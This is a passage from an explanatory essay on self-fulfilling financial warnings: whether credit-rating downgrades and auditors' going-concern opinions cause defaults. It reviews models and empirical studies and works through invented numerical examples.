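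After the setback, an A is no longer accurate because the risk of default at that rating is 11%. If the agency moves the firm to BBB, the extra interest raises the risk to 21%, and at BB it is 31%. Both are too high for the rating. Only B is accurate, with a risk of 46%. Expected earnings have fallen by just 6%, from 10 to 9.4, but the firm drops from A to B and its risk rises by 41 percentage points from the original 5%. The lower earnings account for 6 of those points and the higher interest for the other 35. S&P has called this kind of collapse a credit cliff.

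How often a downgrade could push a real firm into default depends on how steeply the firm's interest rises. In Manso's fully worked numerical example, the model has three equilibria. The expected cost of bankruptcy is about 10% of the value of the firm's assets in the harshest and close to zero in the most lenient. But the low rating in this example raises the after-tax interest bill from 0.75 to 1.3, while the firm's cash flow averages 1 in the long run. After a downgrade, the firm therefore cannot cover its interest in a normal year. Disney's loan had nothing like this effect, though a large collateral demand or a refusal to renew short-term debt could.

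The result also depends on how earnings behave. Manso's example assumes they tend to return to a normal level, an assumption that several empirical studies support. If earnings instead follow geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which percentage changes are random and past losses don't tend to reverse, there is always exactly one equilibrium.

Competition between rating agencies could raise or lower defaults, depending on the loan contract. Suppose the contract sets the interest by the lower of two ratings, and both agencies are lenient. If one turns harsh, the firm's interest goes up and it defaults sooner. The harsh agency's ratings are then accurate and its rival's are not, so an agency that wants to beat its rival has a reason to switch to harsh ratings, which can remove the lenient outcome. If the contract uses the higher rating, the same reasoning leaves only the lenient outcome.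 Manso cites a check of 50 loan contracts, of which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

Manso's remedy is for borrowers to pay the agency a small fee for as long as they stay in business. The agency would then have a slight interest in their survival, which would lead it to choose the most lenient of the accurate policies. Stress tests could have the opposite effect. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Moody's began to test whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. The firm in the example above might fail such a test because its risk at B is 40%, even though an A would have been accurate and much less dangerous.

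The fee only breaks ties between equally accurate ratings. After the setback, an agency that put accuracy first would have to publish B. Keeping the A would understate the firm's default risk by little more than a percentage point, but would leave that risk 35 points lower than a B would. Manso doesn't propose that agencies give up accuracy in this way, but the example shows that a small gain in accuracy can do a lot of harm.

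Real rating agencies seem to be lenient even when it makes their ratings less accurate. Herpfer and Maturana found that when a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, agencies were about 26% less likely to make it. They attribute this to the fees borrowers pay, since agencies were most reluctant to downgrade the clients that were potentially most profitable. The pattern also held for firms rated far above junk, which a downgrade would hardly have threatened. Among firms with the same rating, those with more to lose from a downgrade were closer to default, so the leniency had made the ratings less accurate.

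### When creditors interpret the rating

In Manso's model, the rating affects the firm only through its interest bill. Holden, Natvik and Vigier (2016), in *Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises*, instead study creditors who read the rating and decide whether to renew their loans. They find that an agency that tries to rate accurately makes default less likely when credit is easy to get and more likely when it is scarce.

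Each creditor has a private estimate of the borrower's reserves. The agency has its own estimate and publishes a good or bad rating, aiming only to predict correctly whether the borrower will default. The borrower defaults if it owes more than its reserves to the creditors who want their money back. A creditor renews its loan only if the chance of repayment is high enough, and creditors require a higher chance when they need cash.

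This example applies their formulas to invented numbers. A borrower owes 100 in total, and every estimate of its reserves, including the agency's, can be wrong by up to 100 in either direction. Money is tight, so creditors renew only if they think the chance of repayment is at least 60%. Without an agency, the borrower defaults if its reserves are below 60. A bad rating raises this threshold to 68, while a good rating leaves it at 60.

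When money is tight, a bad rating has more effect than a good one because a creditor on the verge of leaving is still fairly optimistic, with a private estimate of about 80. A good rating doesn't surprise this creditor, but a bad one rules out some of the high values that made lending attractive. When money is easy and creditors require only a 40% chance, a good rating lowers the breaking point from 40 to 32 and a bad one has no effect.

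In the tight case, an observer who had the same information as the agency but kept quiet would predict default whenever the estimated reserves were below 60. The agency, which aims only to be accurate, gives a bad rating whenever they are below 64, because the rating itself makes default more likely.

The effects in this example are modest. The overall risk of default is the same as if the breaking point had moved from 60 to 64. If the agency's information is less accurate than the creditors' own, ratings have no effect in a middle range of conditions. But a very accurate agency can decide the outcome, because all creditors may follow its rating.

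An earlier version, *An Equilibrium Theory of Credit Rating* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2014), contradicts Manso's advice that agencies should favour borrowers. If creditors know that an agency does this, they discount its good ratings and take its bad ones more seriously, because even a lenient agency could not avoid giving them. On average, the bias then increases defaults. The results differ because interest rates in Manso's model follow the rating mechanically, while creditors in the other model can adjust for the bias. Leniency is therefore more likely to help a firm whose contracts contain rating triggers than one that must persuade lenders to renew its loans.

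### What downgrades do to interest and investment

To measure the effect of a rating, researchers need firms whose ratings changed for reasons unrelated to their own condition. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) identifies such firms using the sovereign ceiling, the rating agencies' practice of rarely rating a company above its government. When agencies downgrade a government, they usually downgrade companies at the ceiling too, while slightly weaker companies below the ceiling can keep their ratings.

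The researchers compared 73 firms rated at or above their government with firms rated below it in the same country and year that were similar in characteristics such as size, debt, state ownership and dependence on government spending. In the year of the government's downgrade, investment at the 73 firms fell by 8.9 percentage points, from 26.6% of their capital to 17.7%, while investment at the comparison firms fell by 2.6 points. The simple difference between the two drops is about 6 points, but the researchers' preferred estimate of the difference, which corrects for imperfect matches, is also 8.9 points. Bond yields also rose more for firms rated at or above their government than for firms rated below it.

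Worsening business conditions can't easily explain these results, since they should have hurt the weaker firms at least as much. But a government's downgrade usually comes in a crisis, when firms have few other ways to raise money, so the same downgrade might do less damage in calmer times.

Other studies separate the legal force of a rating from the information in it. Manso cites work by Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan on Dominion, a smaller rating agency whose ratings American regulators began to accept. Yields then fell on the bonds of firms that Dominion rated higher than its established rivals did. Investors could already see Dominion's ratings, so the main change was in what those ratings allowed them to do. Another study found that some bonds rose in price when a 2005 change in the rules of the Lehman Brothers bond indices moved them from junk to investment grade.

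Ratings can also affect yields by giving investors information. In 1982 Moody's split its grades into finer ones, so that a firm rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Yields moved in line with the finer ratings, although nothing had happened to the firms. Here investors may simply have learned something about the firms from Moody's, whereas the Dominion result is hard to explain without the regulations.

Fulop (2006), in *Feedback Effects of Rating Downgrades*, fitted a model of company value to the share prices and ratings of American firms that had lost investment grade. He estimated that the downgrade itself cost them about 7% of the value of their assets on average, though the loss was statistically significant for only a third of the firms. A 7% loss could bankrupt a firm whose debts were nearly as large as its assets, but most firms would survive it. Fulop had no comparison group like the one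 in the sovereign-ceiling study, so his estimate relies on the model to separate the harm done by the downgrade from the harm done by the bad news that prompted it.

### Do they also cause defaults?

None of these studies measures how many defaults downgrades caused. That would be hard to do with the sovereign-ceiling method, because defaults are rare and the sample has only 73 firms, which were among the safest borrowers in their countries.

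The closest evidence comes from Argentina. The central bank kept a register in which each bank graded its borrowers from 1, the safest, to 5. Until 1998 it generally shared a borrower's entries with other banks only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total or had already received a grade of 3 or worse. In April 1998 it announced that it would share almost all entries, including grades from January onwards that banks had expected to remain private. It was switching from magnetic tape to CD-ROMs, which made distribution cheap. For several months, each bank knew that other banks would see the poor grades it had given, but it could not yet see most of the grades they had given.

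*Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) compared firms that owed slightly less than $200,000 with firms that owed slightly more, whose credit grades were already public. After the announcement that the smaller borrowers' grades would become public too, banks that had given one of these firms a poor grade cut their lending to it, although they had learned nothing new about it. Columbia Business School's summary of the later published study, *Study Reveals Implications of the Incentive to Coordinate Among Bank Lenders* (2012), puts the cut at 19.8% and reports that more than one in twenty of the firms with a poor grade defaulted because of the announcement. Firms that borrowed from only one bank were unaffected, as we would expect if the harm came from each bank's fear of what the others would do.

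This is an inducement effect of more than five percentage points, caused by the prospect of publication alone, but its exact size is uncertain. The 2008 draft reported that lending fell 15% in the first month and that the monthly default rate rose 13 percentage points.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to large companies with agency ratings. They can often raise money elsewhere, but they may also have thousands of bondholders, who will find it harder to agree on a rescue than a few banks would. A firm can also respond to a downgrade by making itself safer. Almeida and colleagues cite evidence that downgraded firms reduce their debt. Conversely, McCombs School of Business' *Credit Ratings Can Shape Corporate Financial Decisions* reports that some companies borrowed more after Moody's changed a method in a way that made them look less risky. Downgrades may therefore cause some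 defaults and prevent others, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Do ratings just follow the market?

Agencies have a good defence, because investors usually know about the trouble first. Enron is the standard example. In October 2001 it reported a quarterly loss of $618 million, and on 8 November it admitted overstating its earnings by more than half a billion dollars since 1997. Its share price fell to $8.41 that day, yet the agencies still rated it investment grade. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Rating the Raters*, they cut it to junk on 28 November, when the shares were trading at just over a dollar. Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later.

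Enron's downgrade came late, but it made $3.3 billion of liabilities payable, according to *Enron downgraded to junk bond status; bankruptcy a risk* (de Rouffignac, 2001). *Why Credit Agencies Didn't Switch Off Enron*, a newspaper article of the time, put the figure at $3.9 billion. Given its false accounts, Enron would very probably have failed anyway, so the downgrade mostly affected when it failed.

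People can react to a downgrade before it happens, so the order of events can't show whether downgrades cause defaults. The same article reports that worry about a downgrade had pushed Enron to agree to merge with a rival, Dynegy, weeks earlier, and that Enron pledged some of its best assets to raise cash. Shareholders who foresaw the downgrade would have sold early too. Part of the fall in share price before a downgrade may therefore be caused by the expectation of it, as with Silicon Valley Bank.

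In 2010, Makram El-Shagi objected to blaming the agencies for the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s. If they obviously and repeatedly get things wrong, as their critics claim, investors would have little reason to follow them. El-Shagi also noted that many of the downgrades came near the end of the crisis or even afterwards. The first argument works against the idea that investors naively believe ratings, but it is much weaker against triggers and regulations, which take effect whether or not anyone believes the agency. If a downgrade contains no news, any harm that follows it must come from the reaction to it.

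### Governments and the euro-area crisis

In 2010 Greece was struggling to refinance its debts, and rating agencies kept downgrading it. On 6 May Angela Merkel and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote a joint letter complaining that an agency had downgraded Greece before the size of its rescue package was known. They suggested that agencies were helping to spread the crisis. The fear was that a downgrade would raise a government's interest costs, the higher costs would weaken its finances, and the agencies would then downgrade it again.

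Governments are partly protected from such a spiral because a higher rate applies only to new and renewed debt. Suppose a country's debt equals one year's output and it renews an eighth of that debt each year. If its interest rate rises by three percentage points, it will pay about 0.4% of output more in interest in the first year. The rate has to stay high for years to do serious damage, unless lenders refuse to renew its debt at all.

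El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2016), in *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*, looked for the spiral in data on 46 countries from 1980 onwards. They estimated how ratings and yields respond to each other, allowing for larger effects at low ratings and for differences between upgrades and downgrades. These responses pulled countries slowly towards high ratings and low yields, whereas a spiral would have pulled some towards default. When they simulated past downgrades, the usual interaction of ratings and yields could not reproduce the worst rises in interest rates. They therefore attribute those rises mostly to changes in the countries' real condition or to investors' corrected view of it.

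However, they found that downgrades at the bottom of the scale raised borrowing costs sharply. A fall from B+ to B- raised yields by up to about 3 percentage points and kept them higher for more than six years. A fall from B- to CCC raised them by more than 12 points at the peak. For higher-rated countries the effect was not statistically significant. In their simulations, countries took a median of about 80 years to get from default to an AA- rating. A country recovering that slowly could easily suffer another crisis on the way.

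Studies of the euro area have reached different conclusions. One found that a cut in Greece's rating in December 2009 raised the cost of insuring other European governments' debt against default. Another found that investors mostly had not anticipated rating changes one or two months ahead, which suggests that the ratings contained some news. It also found that markets adjusted quickly, which makes a long spiral less likely.

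The 46-country study is good evidence against a regular spiral but weaker evidence against a rare panic. Its model contains only ratings and yields. If lenders suddenly pulled out of one country because each expected the others to do the same, the jump in yields would appear in the model as an outside shock, much like a jump caused by bad economic news.

The fall in yields after the summer of 2012 suggests that panic played some part in their earlier rise. Yields in the most troubled euro-area countries fell quickly while their ratings stayed very low. The European Central Bank's promise to support their bonds may explain this, although the agencies may also have become more cautious than investors. If the promise was the reason, much of the earlier rise probably came from lenders' fear that others would stop lending, and the low ratings did little harm once that fear had gone.

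## Do auditors' going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies?

Going-concern opinions probably cause some bankruptcies, but nobody knows how many. American firms that receive an opinion go bankrupt about fifteen times as often as firms that don't. The more auditors know about a firm that outsiders don't, the less of this gap the opinions cause. In the most detailed study, the estimated average effect of an opinion on the probability of bankruptcy falls from 10 percentage points to 0.3 as the researchers assume that auditors know more.

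### How an opinion could push a firm under

Some of the harm is written into contracts. Papakostas and colleagues cite research showing that loan agreements often raise the interest rate automatically when the borrower receives a going-concern opinion. They also cite evidence that S&P tends to downgrade firms after an opinion, and a downgrade may activate clauses tied to the firm's credit rating in its other contracts.

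Suppliers can do as much damage as lenders. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of materials a month and pays for them after 60 days, so it owes its suppliers about $20 million. If they all demand payment on delivery, the firm has to find an extra $20 million within two months, even though its sales and costs haven't changed. *The Real Effects of Going Concern Information on Investment Decisions* (Enomoto and Asano, 2025) cites evidence that suppliers may cut credit to firms with a going-concern warning. It also cites a study in which bank directors relied less on a firm's accounts, and tended to decide against lending, when the audit report contained a section on going-concern doubts.

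Investors often react before the opinion appears. *Does the market know?* compared firms about to receive an opinion with similar distressed firms that did not receive one. In the 30 days before the announcement, the first group's shares did about 10 percentage points worse, and short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, increased their bets. If these investors had noticed the firms' problems themselves, they learned little from the opinion. If they had guessed that an opinion was coming, some of its harm came before publication, as with the downgrade of Silicon Valley Bank.

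### Why auditors hesitate

An auditor can lose money whether or not it warns that a client may fail. If it gives no warning and the client fails, investors may sue. If it warns, the client may hire another auditor, or may fail and stop paying fees.

Papakostas and colleagues argue that auditors' fear of lawsuits outweighs any wish to protect the client, because auditors are much more likely to be sued for missing a bankruptcy than for raising a false alarm. They also sketch a model in which the auditor only wants to avoid costly mistakes. Surprisingly, this auditor issues more warnings if it realises that they are self-fulfilling.

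Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an auditor loses 1 from a false alarm and 4 from a missed bankruptcy, and that the client's risk of bankruptcy is 15% without a going-concern opinion and 45% with one. Staying silent has an expected loss of 0.15 × 4 = 0.60. An auditor who ignores the opinion's effect puts the chance of a false alarm at 85%, which makes the expected loss from issuing the opinion 0.85, and so stays silent. An auditor who accounts for the effect puts that chance at 55%. The expected loss from issuing the opinion is then 0.55, so this auditor issues it, but only because the opinion itself makes bankruptcy more likely.

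The model leaves out the fees the auditor loses if the client goes bankrupt or leaves, and these can reverse the result. In *Going-concern judgments* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 2003), people played auditors and clients. The auditor told the client whether it expected the business to survive and whether it intended to issue a going-concern opinion, and the client could then switch to another auditor. When opinions were self-fulfilling, auditors issued fewer of them and clients switched more often, especially when the audit evidence was a poor guide to the future.

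Real clients also leave auditors who issue going-concern opinions. Belgian companies must hire an audit firm for three years at a time, so the threat to leave is most credible in the third year. *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* found that clients were four times as likely to switch at the end of the term if they received a going-concern opinion in the final year rather than in one of the previous two. In the United States, most of the distressed firms in a study by Jong-Hag Choi, Heesun Chung and colleagues shopped around for a lenient auditor, according to the American Accounting Association. Those that did were less likely to receive a going-concern opinion and more likely to misstate their accounts.

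This behaviour distorts the records that researchers use. If auditors warn only when they are nearly certain a firm will fail, warned firms will fail more often, and the opinions will look more accurate or more harmful than if auditors warned freely. Opinion shopping has the opposite effect, because it moves some of the weakest firms into the group without a warning.

### The fifteenfold gap

Papakostas and colleagues combined audit reports, company accounts and bankruptcy filings for listed American firms from 2000 to 2014. Their dataset has 20,773 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

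| | Observations | Bankrupt within a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a going-concern opinion | 1,535 | 282 | 18.4% |
| Without one | 19,238 | 240 | 1.2% |

The bankruptcy rate in the following year was 14.7 times as high for companies that received a going-concern opinion as for those that didn't, a difference of 17 percentage points. But more than four in five opinions were not followed by a bankruptcy that year, and 46% of the bankruptcies were at companies that had not received an opinion.

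If the opinions caused the whole gap, they caused about 263 of the 282 bankruptcies that followed them. But auditors pick out weak firms, and some of that weakness isn't public. The researchers could allow for factors such as a firm's size, debts, cash, profits, share price and credit rating, but not for the auditor's private information.

Auditors can know more about a company's problems than its filed accounts show. The Dutch fashion company Mexx went bankrupt in March 2015. According to Bosman's *Accountability under pressure*, its administrator later reported that the auditor, Deloitte, had privately warned the managers in June 2014 about the company's survival. In September 2014, Mexx filed only unaudited accounts for the previous year, so a researcher working from those accounts would not have known about Deloitte's warning.

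Gutierrez, Krupa and colleagues (2020) found in *Do going concern opinions provide incremental information to predict corporate defaults?* that the opinions improve predictions of default even when the forecaster already has financial ratios, market data and credit ratings. This could be because auditors have private information or because their opinions cause defaults.

One way to judge the gap is to ask how strong the private information must be to explain all of it. The usual measure is the E-value, which for a ratio RR is

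RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

To explain the raw ratio of 14.7 completely, a hidden factor would have to be linked to both going-concern opinions and bankruptcies by a ratio of about 29. That would be a very strong hidden cause in a medical study, but it is less far-fetched here because auditors look for facts that predict failure before deciding on their opinion. For example, news that a firm will miss its next loan payment could easily raise the chances of both by that much.

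### A hidden variable for what the auditor knows

To get around auditors' private information, researchers sometimes look for an outside influence on which firms get a going-concern opinion, such as having a stricter auditor, but firms choose their own auditors. Papakostas and colleagues therefore calculated the effect of an opinion under a range of assumptions about what the auditor privately knew.

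They first estimated three probabilities that the data can show for a firm with given public characteristics: that it gets an opinion and goes bankrupt, that it gets one and survives, and that it goes bankrupt without one. Their machine-learning method adds up 100 small decision trees, each of which sorts firms by questions such as whether their debts exceed a certain share of their assets.

They then gave each firm a hidden number, u, for everything relevant that the auditor knows and the public data do not reveal. A positive u is bad news and a negative u is good news. It enters three formulas:

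P(opinion) = Φ(g + u)

P(bankruptcy with an opinion) = Φ(b₁ + u)

P(bankruptcy without an opinion) = Φ(b₀ + u)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of g, b₁ and b₀ depend on the firm's public characteristics. Bad private news makes both a going-concern opinion and a bankruptcy more likely. The gap between b₁ and b₀ represents the effect of the opinion.

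Next, the researchers assumed a distribution for u, such as a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. That left three unknowns for each firm (g, b₁ and b₀), which a computer could solve for by matching three estimated probabilities. They then calculated the firm's average risk of bankruptcy with and without an opinion, using the same distribution of u for both. This removes the bias in the raw comparison, where the warned firms are mostly those with bad private news.

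They repeated the calculation with other distributions. All of them can match the observed rates, so the data cannot show which is right.

A firm might have a 2% risk of bankruptcy when the auditor has no unusual information and issues no opinion. Private news one standard deviation worse than average would raise this risk to only 2.5% if σ is 0.1, but to 6% if σ is 0.5 and about 15% if σ is 1. Roughly one firm in six has private news at least that bad.

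| Assumed private information | Average of the firms' ratios | Average risk without an opinion | Average risk with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little (σ = 0.1) | 111 | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Moderate (σ = 0.5) | 33.9 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| A lot (σ = 1) | 4.08 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Mostly good news (σ about 0.9) | 27.8 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Mostly bad news (σ about 1.05) | 1.51 | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The last two rows use lopsided distributions. In the "mostly bad news" case, three in four firms have hidden problems, some of them severe. Auditors warn many of the firms with severe problems, which would often have failed anyway, so the opinions explain very little of the gap. The difference in risk is 10 percentage points in the first row and 0.3 in the last.

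These averages cover all the firms in the data, most of which never came close to receiving a going-concern opinion. If the same increases applied to the 1,535 observations where a firm did receive one, the opinions would have caused about 153 bankruptcies in the first row, 11 in the σ = 1 row and 4 in the last. The true numbers would probably be higher under each assumption, because warned firms are weaker than average and an opinion would harm them more.

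### Why the ratios are so large for safe firms

The average ratio (111) is much higher than the raw ratio (15) because the researchers calculated a ratio for each firm and then averaged the ratios, which gives enormous weight to very safe firms.

Apple in 2001 is their most striking example. With σ = 0.5, they estimate that a going-concern opinion would have raised its risk of bankruptcy from about 0.1% to 2.4%. Their average estimate of the ratio between the two risks is 247, with a 95% interval from 11 to 1,392. The interval is wide because a tiny change in a risk close to zero has a huge effect on the ratio. For the video-rental chain Blockbuster in 2009, the estimated risk rises from 2.9% to 10.7%. The ratio is only about 4, but the increase in percentage points is more than three times Apple's. Apple's auditor would also have had no reason to issue an opinion, so the model had to estimate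 its effect from very different firms.

Dividing the average risk with an opinion by the average risk without one (the last two columns of the table) gives much smaller ratios of about 7.5, 3.2 and 1.3 as σ rises from 0.1 to 1, and 1.1 in the "mostly bad news" case. These ratios are a better guide to how many bankruptcies the opinions could cause.

The largest percentage-point increases in bankruptcy risk were among firms with heavy debts, an S&P rating and large assets. In the group with the greatest increase, the risk rose from 7.3% to 19.3% with σ = 0.5. The researchers find this pattern reassuring because loan terms and downgrades are plausible ways for an opinion to do harm, and they did not build either into the model. Heavy debt is weaker support than it seems, because the same shift in b produces a larger increase for any firm already at some risk. The credit rating is more interesting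 because having one is not itself a sign of weakness.

### How much do auditors know?

The answer depends mostly on σ, and a wrong guess about it can be very misleading. In one of the researchers' simulations, the true average ratio was 3.1, but they estimated 11.3 when they assumed too little private information. In another, the true ratio was 8.6, but they estimated 1.4 when they assumed too much.

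A value of 0.1 is hard to believe, because an auditor spends weeks inside a company and sees its bank correspondence and plans, which must sometimes change the outlook by more than half a percentage point. So the ratio of 111 is best read as what we would conclude if auditors knew almost nothing.

An older method, the bivariate probit model, is meant to estimate the amount of private information from the data. It gave a correlation ρ of 0.42 between the hidden causes of opinions and those of bankruptcies. Papakostas and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a σ of 0.49. But the formula earlier in their paper, σ = √(ρ / (1 − ρ)), gives 0.85, which is closer to the σ = 1 row of the table. This is weak evidence, because the probit estimate depends on a rigid choice of formula that may be wrong. Still, it suggests that the average effect is nearer to 1 percentage point than to 10.

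The researchers conclude that going-concern opinions seem to cause at least some bankruptcies, and that private information "would have to be extreme to rule this out entirely". That is probably true, but their method makes it hard to reach any other conclusion.

### The assumption that a warning never helps

The researchers assume that a going-concern opinion never reduces a firm's risk of bankruptcy. They impose this constraint when they estimate the observed rates and again when they solve for b₁ and b₀. They call the assumption "uncontroversial", but an opinion could reduce the risk by prompting managers to cut costs or owners to put in more money.

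Because of this limit, the estimated ratio can never fall below 1, so every interval for the average ratio lies above 1, as expected. For several individual firms, including the airline JetBlue in 2007 and the theme-park company Six Flags in 2009, the interval starts at exactly 1.00. We can't tell how far below 1 those intervals would have gone without the limit.

The older bivariate probit model had no such limit and produced some negative estimates, which Papakostas and colleagues take as a sign that the model fits the problem badly. They may be right, since the model is unreliable for other reasons too. But if opinions sometimes save firms, a good model should also produce some negative estimates.

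The researchers interpret the difference in risk, in percentage points, as the probability that an opinion caused a bankruptcy. This is correct only under the assumption that no opinion ever prevents one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opinions ruin 6 of every 100 warned firms and save another 4. The difference is 2 points, although the opinions caused 6 bankruptcies. If they instead ruin 4 and save 6, they prevent more bankruptcies than they cause, but the model cannot show this.

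If going-concern opinions rescue some firms and ruin others, their average effect combines the two. They could therefore ruin many firms even if their average effect were zero, so allowing for rescues would not necessarily make opinions look harmless.

### Comparisons between similar firms

Most other studies compare warned firms with unwarned firms that look equally weak on paper, and they usually find that the warned firms fail more often. The Belgian study of auditor switching also reported that opinions significantly raised the probability of bankruptcy. *Prediction versus Inducement and the Informational Efficiency of Going Concern Opinions* (Gerakos, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) addressed the problem directly, and other accounting researchers cite it as evidence that opinions hasten bankruptcy. But it has three authors in common with the later study by Papakostas and colleagues, which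 uses a similar list of firm characteristics, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Gleason, Nagle and colleagues (2022), in *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy*, matched American firms by their risk of distress and also found that those with going-concern opinions were more likely to go bankrupt. The gap was wider around 2002, when Enron and other scandals led Congress to tighten the rules on accounts and audits, but the financial crisis of 2007–2008 did not widen it. Frey (2014) found that going-concern opinions for listed German companies were likewise associated with a higher probability that the business would close, except during the global financial crisis, when he found no effect.

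The lack of an added effect in the financial crisis fits the idea that going-concern opinions harm firms by frightening lenders. If banks are refusing credit to almost every weak firm, a warning about one of them makes little difference. But auditors may have issued opinions more freely in the crisis. In Japan, the number of firms with going-concern disclosures rose rapidly after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. If the extra warnings went to stronger firms, the average warned firm would have been less likely to fail, even if each opinion did as much harm as before.

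The wider gap around 2002 is just as ambiguous. Frightened investors may have reacted more strongly to opinions, or auditors may have become better at identifying firms that were going to fail. Matching cannot distinguish these explanations because it uses only public information.

### The firms that survive a warning

Bosman doubts that the self-fulfilling effect is strong, because most warned firms survive. Dutch auditors reported 2,716 going-concern opinions for 2012 to 2018, and the firm went bankrupt within three years of the date of the accounts in only 213 cases, about 8%.

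This limits the possible damage, because an opinion cannot have bankrupted a firm that did not go bankrupt. If the count is complete, no more than 8% of the opinions caused a bankruptcy in that period. But 8% could still be a large effect. If only 2% of the same firms would have failed without an opinion (an invented figure), the opinions caused three-quarters of the bankruptcies that followed them. Bosman acknowledges that the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what the bankruptcy rate would have been without the opinions.

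The count may also be too low. Only 11% of the companies that went bankrupt had filed an audit opinion for their last year, so some warnings may never have entered the public record. A firm that avoided bankruptcy may still have been harmed, for example by selling its best assets or closing half its factories.

Enomoto and Asano studied this milder harm in Japan. Since 2009, Japanese companies have had to disclose serious doubts about their survival in two stages. If managers' plans seem good enough to deal with the problem, the company mentions it only in the managers' discussion of the results. If material uncertainty remains, it must also appear in the notes to the accounts and in the audit report.

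Between 2010 and 2020, firms that made either kind of disclosure invested too little compared with distressed firms that made neither. The result for the milder disclosure held up under two methods of matching similar firms, but the result for the more serious one was less robust. Even firms that disclosed a workable plan invested less, perhaps because lenders react to any mention of doubt, or because the plan itself consisted of cutting investment.

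After a going-concern opinion, firms with close ties to a bank cut back less than other firms. A bank that already knows a firm well learns less from a public warning and has less reason to panic, so the difference supports the idea that outsiders' reactions cause part of the harm. However, banks may have kept close ties with the firms they privately expected to recover.

### Looking for warnings that depend on luck

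To measure an opinion's effect more directly, researchers need similar firms that received different opinions for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Even the more recent data do not yet include a clean example.

*Auditor Conservatism*, a 2022 conference paper, uses changes in the value of firms' property to study these opinions. When a building gains value, its owner can borrow more against it, which should make the firm safer. Auditors did not fully allow for this and issued more false alarms to such firms. Because auditors make predictable mistakes, the gap in failure rates cannot be a simple measure of their skill. But property values also affect a firm's survival directly, so changes in those values cannot isolate the effect of the opinion.

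Regulators can also change how many warnings auditors issue. In 2009 the Swedish authorities began to discipline more auditors over going-concern reporting, and auditors then issued more going-concern warnings, both to firms that later failed and to firms that did not. A researcher could compare equally weak firms before and after the change, but it came during a financial crisis, which affected lending and bankruptcies.

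Differences between individual auditors may be more promising. The American Accounting Association's *The Value of Asking Tough Questions* describes a Belgian study of whether an audit partner's natural scepticism affects the decision to issue a going-concern opinion. The researchers gave psychological questionnaires to 136 partners and linked their answers to 19,200 yearly observations of distressed companies from 2008 to 2017. If scepticism does affect the decision, the same data might help to show how the opinions affect firms.

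In a hypothetical example, sceptical audit partners warn 300 of 1,000 distressed firms, and 90 of the 1,000 fail. More trusting partners warn 200 of another 1,000 similar firms, and 80 of those 1,000 fail. The sceptics issue 100 more warnings and 10 more of their firms fail, which suggests that each extra warning raised a firm's risk of failure by 10 percentage points on average.

Comparing the clients of sceptical and lenient auditors would show whether going-concern opinions cause bankruptcies only if the two groups of firms were otherwise alike. Firms choose their auditors, and those with something to hide may avoid sceptical ones. A sceptical partner may also insist that the firm report losses in its accounts, and lenders may react to those losses rather than to the opinion. Audit firms probably match partners to clients by industry and experience rather than by availability, which makes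 the two groups harder to compare.

The comparison would measure the effect on borderline firms, which would receive a going-concern opinion from one audit partner but not from another. These firms are also the most likely to receive an opinion if regulators push auditors to warn more often. The Dutch audit regulator, the AFM, noted a rise in warnings at firms that later went bankrupt in its *Exploratory study on addressing going concern in statutory audits* (2025), and said it wanted the trend to continue. Whether more warnings would help depends on how a warning affects borderline firms, which an average over all firms cannot show.

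## When does a warning prevent the failure, and who should see it?

A warning can prevent a failure if it reaches someone who can repair the firm before its creditors leave. Owners may put in more money, managers may drop a risky plan, or a bank's supervisor may step in. The forecast is then self-defeating, as in the earlier example of a firm that attracts rescuers, and the forecaster seems to have raised a false alarm. Unfortunately, creditors often read the same warning, and they can ruin the firm by leaving.

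### A threatened downgrade

Rating agencies often announce that they are considering a downgrade before they make one. A credit watch means the agency may change a rating, usually within 90 days. A rating outlook gives the rating's likely direction over the next six months to two years. In the meantime, the agency asks the company's managers what they intend to do. In February 2006, for example, S&P put the German energy company E.ON on watch. By August, S&P was saying that E.ON would need yearly cash flow above 20% of its net debt to keep a rating in the A range.

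*Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms* (Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits, 2006) argues that a credit watch is an implicit contract. The firm promises to fix its problems, and the agency holds off the downgrade as long as the firm keeps its promise. The agency relies on lenders who act on ratings to enforce the promise, because it cannot do so itself.

An earlier paper with the same title, by Boot and Milbourn (2002), sets out the model. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a firm borrows 100. A safe plan earns 143 for certain, while a risky plan has an 80% chance of earning 150 and otherwise earns nothing. Lenders want to get 100 back on average, so they ask for 100 if they expect the safe plan and 125 if they expect the risky one.

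| Repayment the lenders ask for (invented) | Owners' gain from the safe plan | Owners' average gain from the risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 40 |
| 115 | 28 | 28 |
| 125 | 18 | 20 |

The safe plan pays better if the lenders expect safety, and the risky plan pays better if they expect risk. A forecast of no default and a forecast of a 20% risk of default are therefore both fixed points, meaning that each is accurate if the lenders believe it.

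Suppose that half the lenders are pension funds that may lend only to firms with a good rating, and that they trust the rating and ask for 100. Even if the other half fear the worst and ask for 125, the average is 112.5, and the owners choose the safe plan. The other lenders can work this out, so they ask for 100 too. The same happens whenever more than 40% of lenders follow the rating. The rating adds no new information about the firm, but it determines which of the two outcomes everyone expects.

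The threat of a downgrade works only because many lenders have to follow ratings, which is also one reason an actual downgrade does damage. Boot and Milbourn add that the mechanism may break down when investors' beliefs differ too widely. They expect this in uncertain times, when the mechanism would be most valuable.

### Do firms on watch repair themselves?

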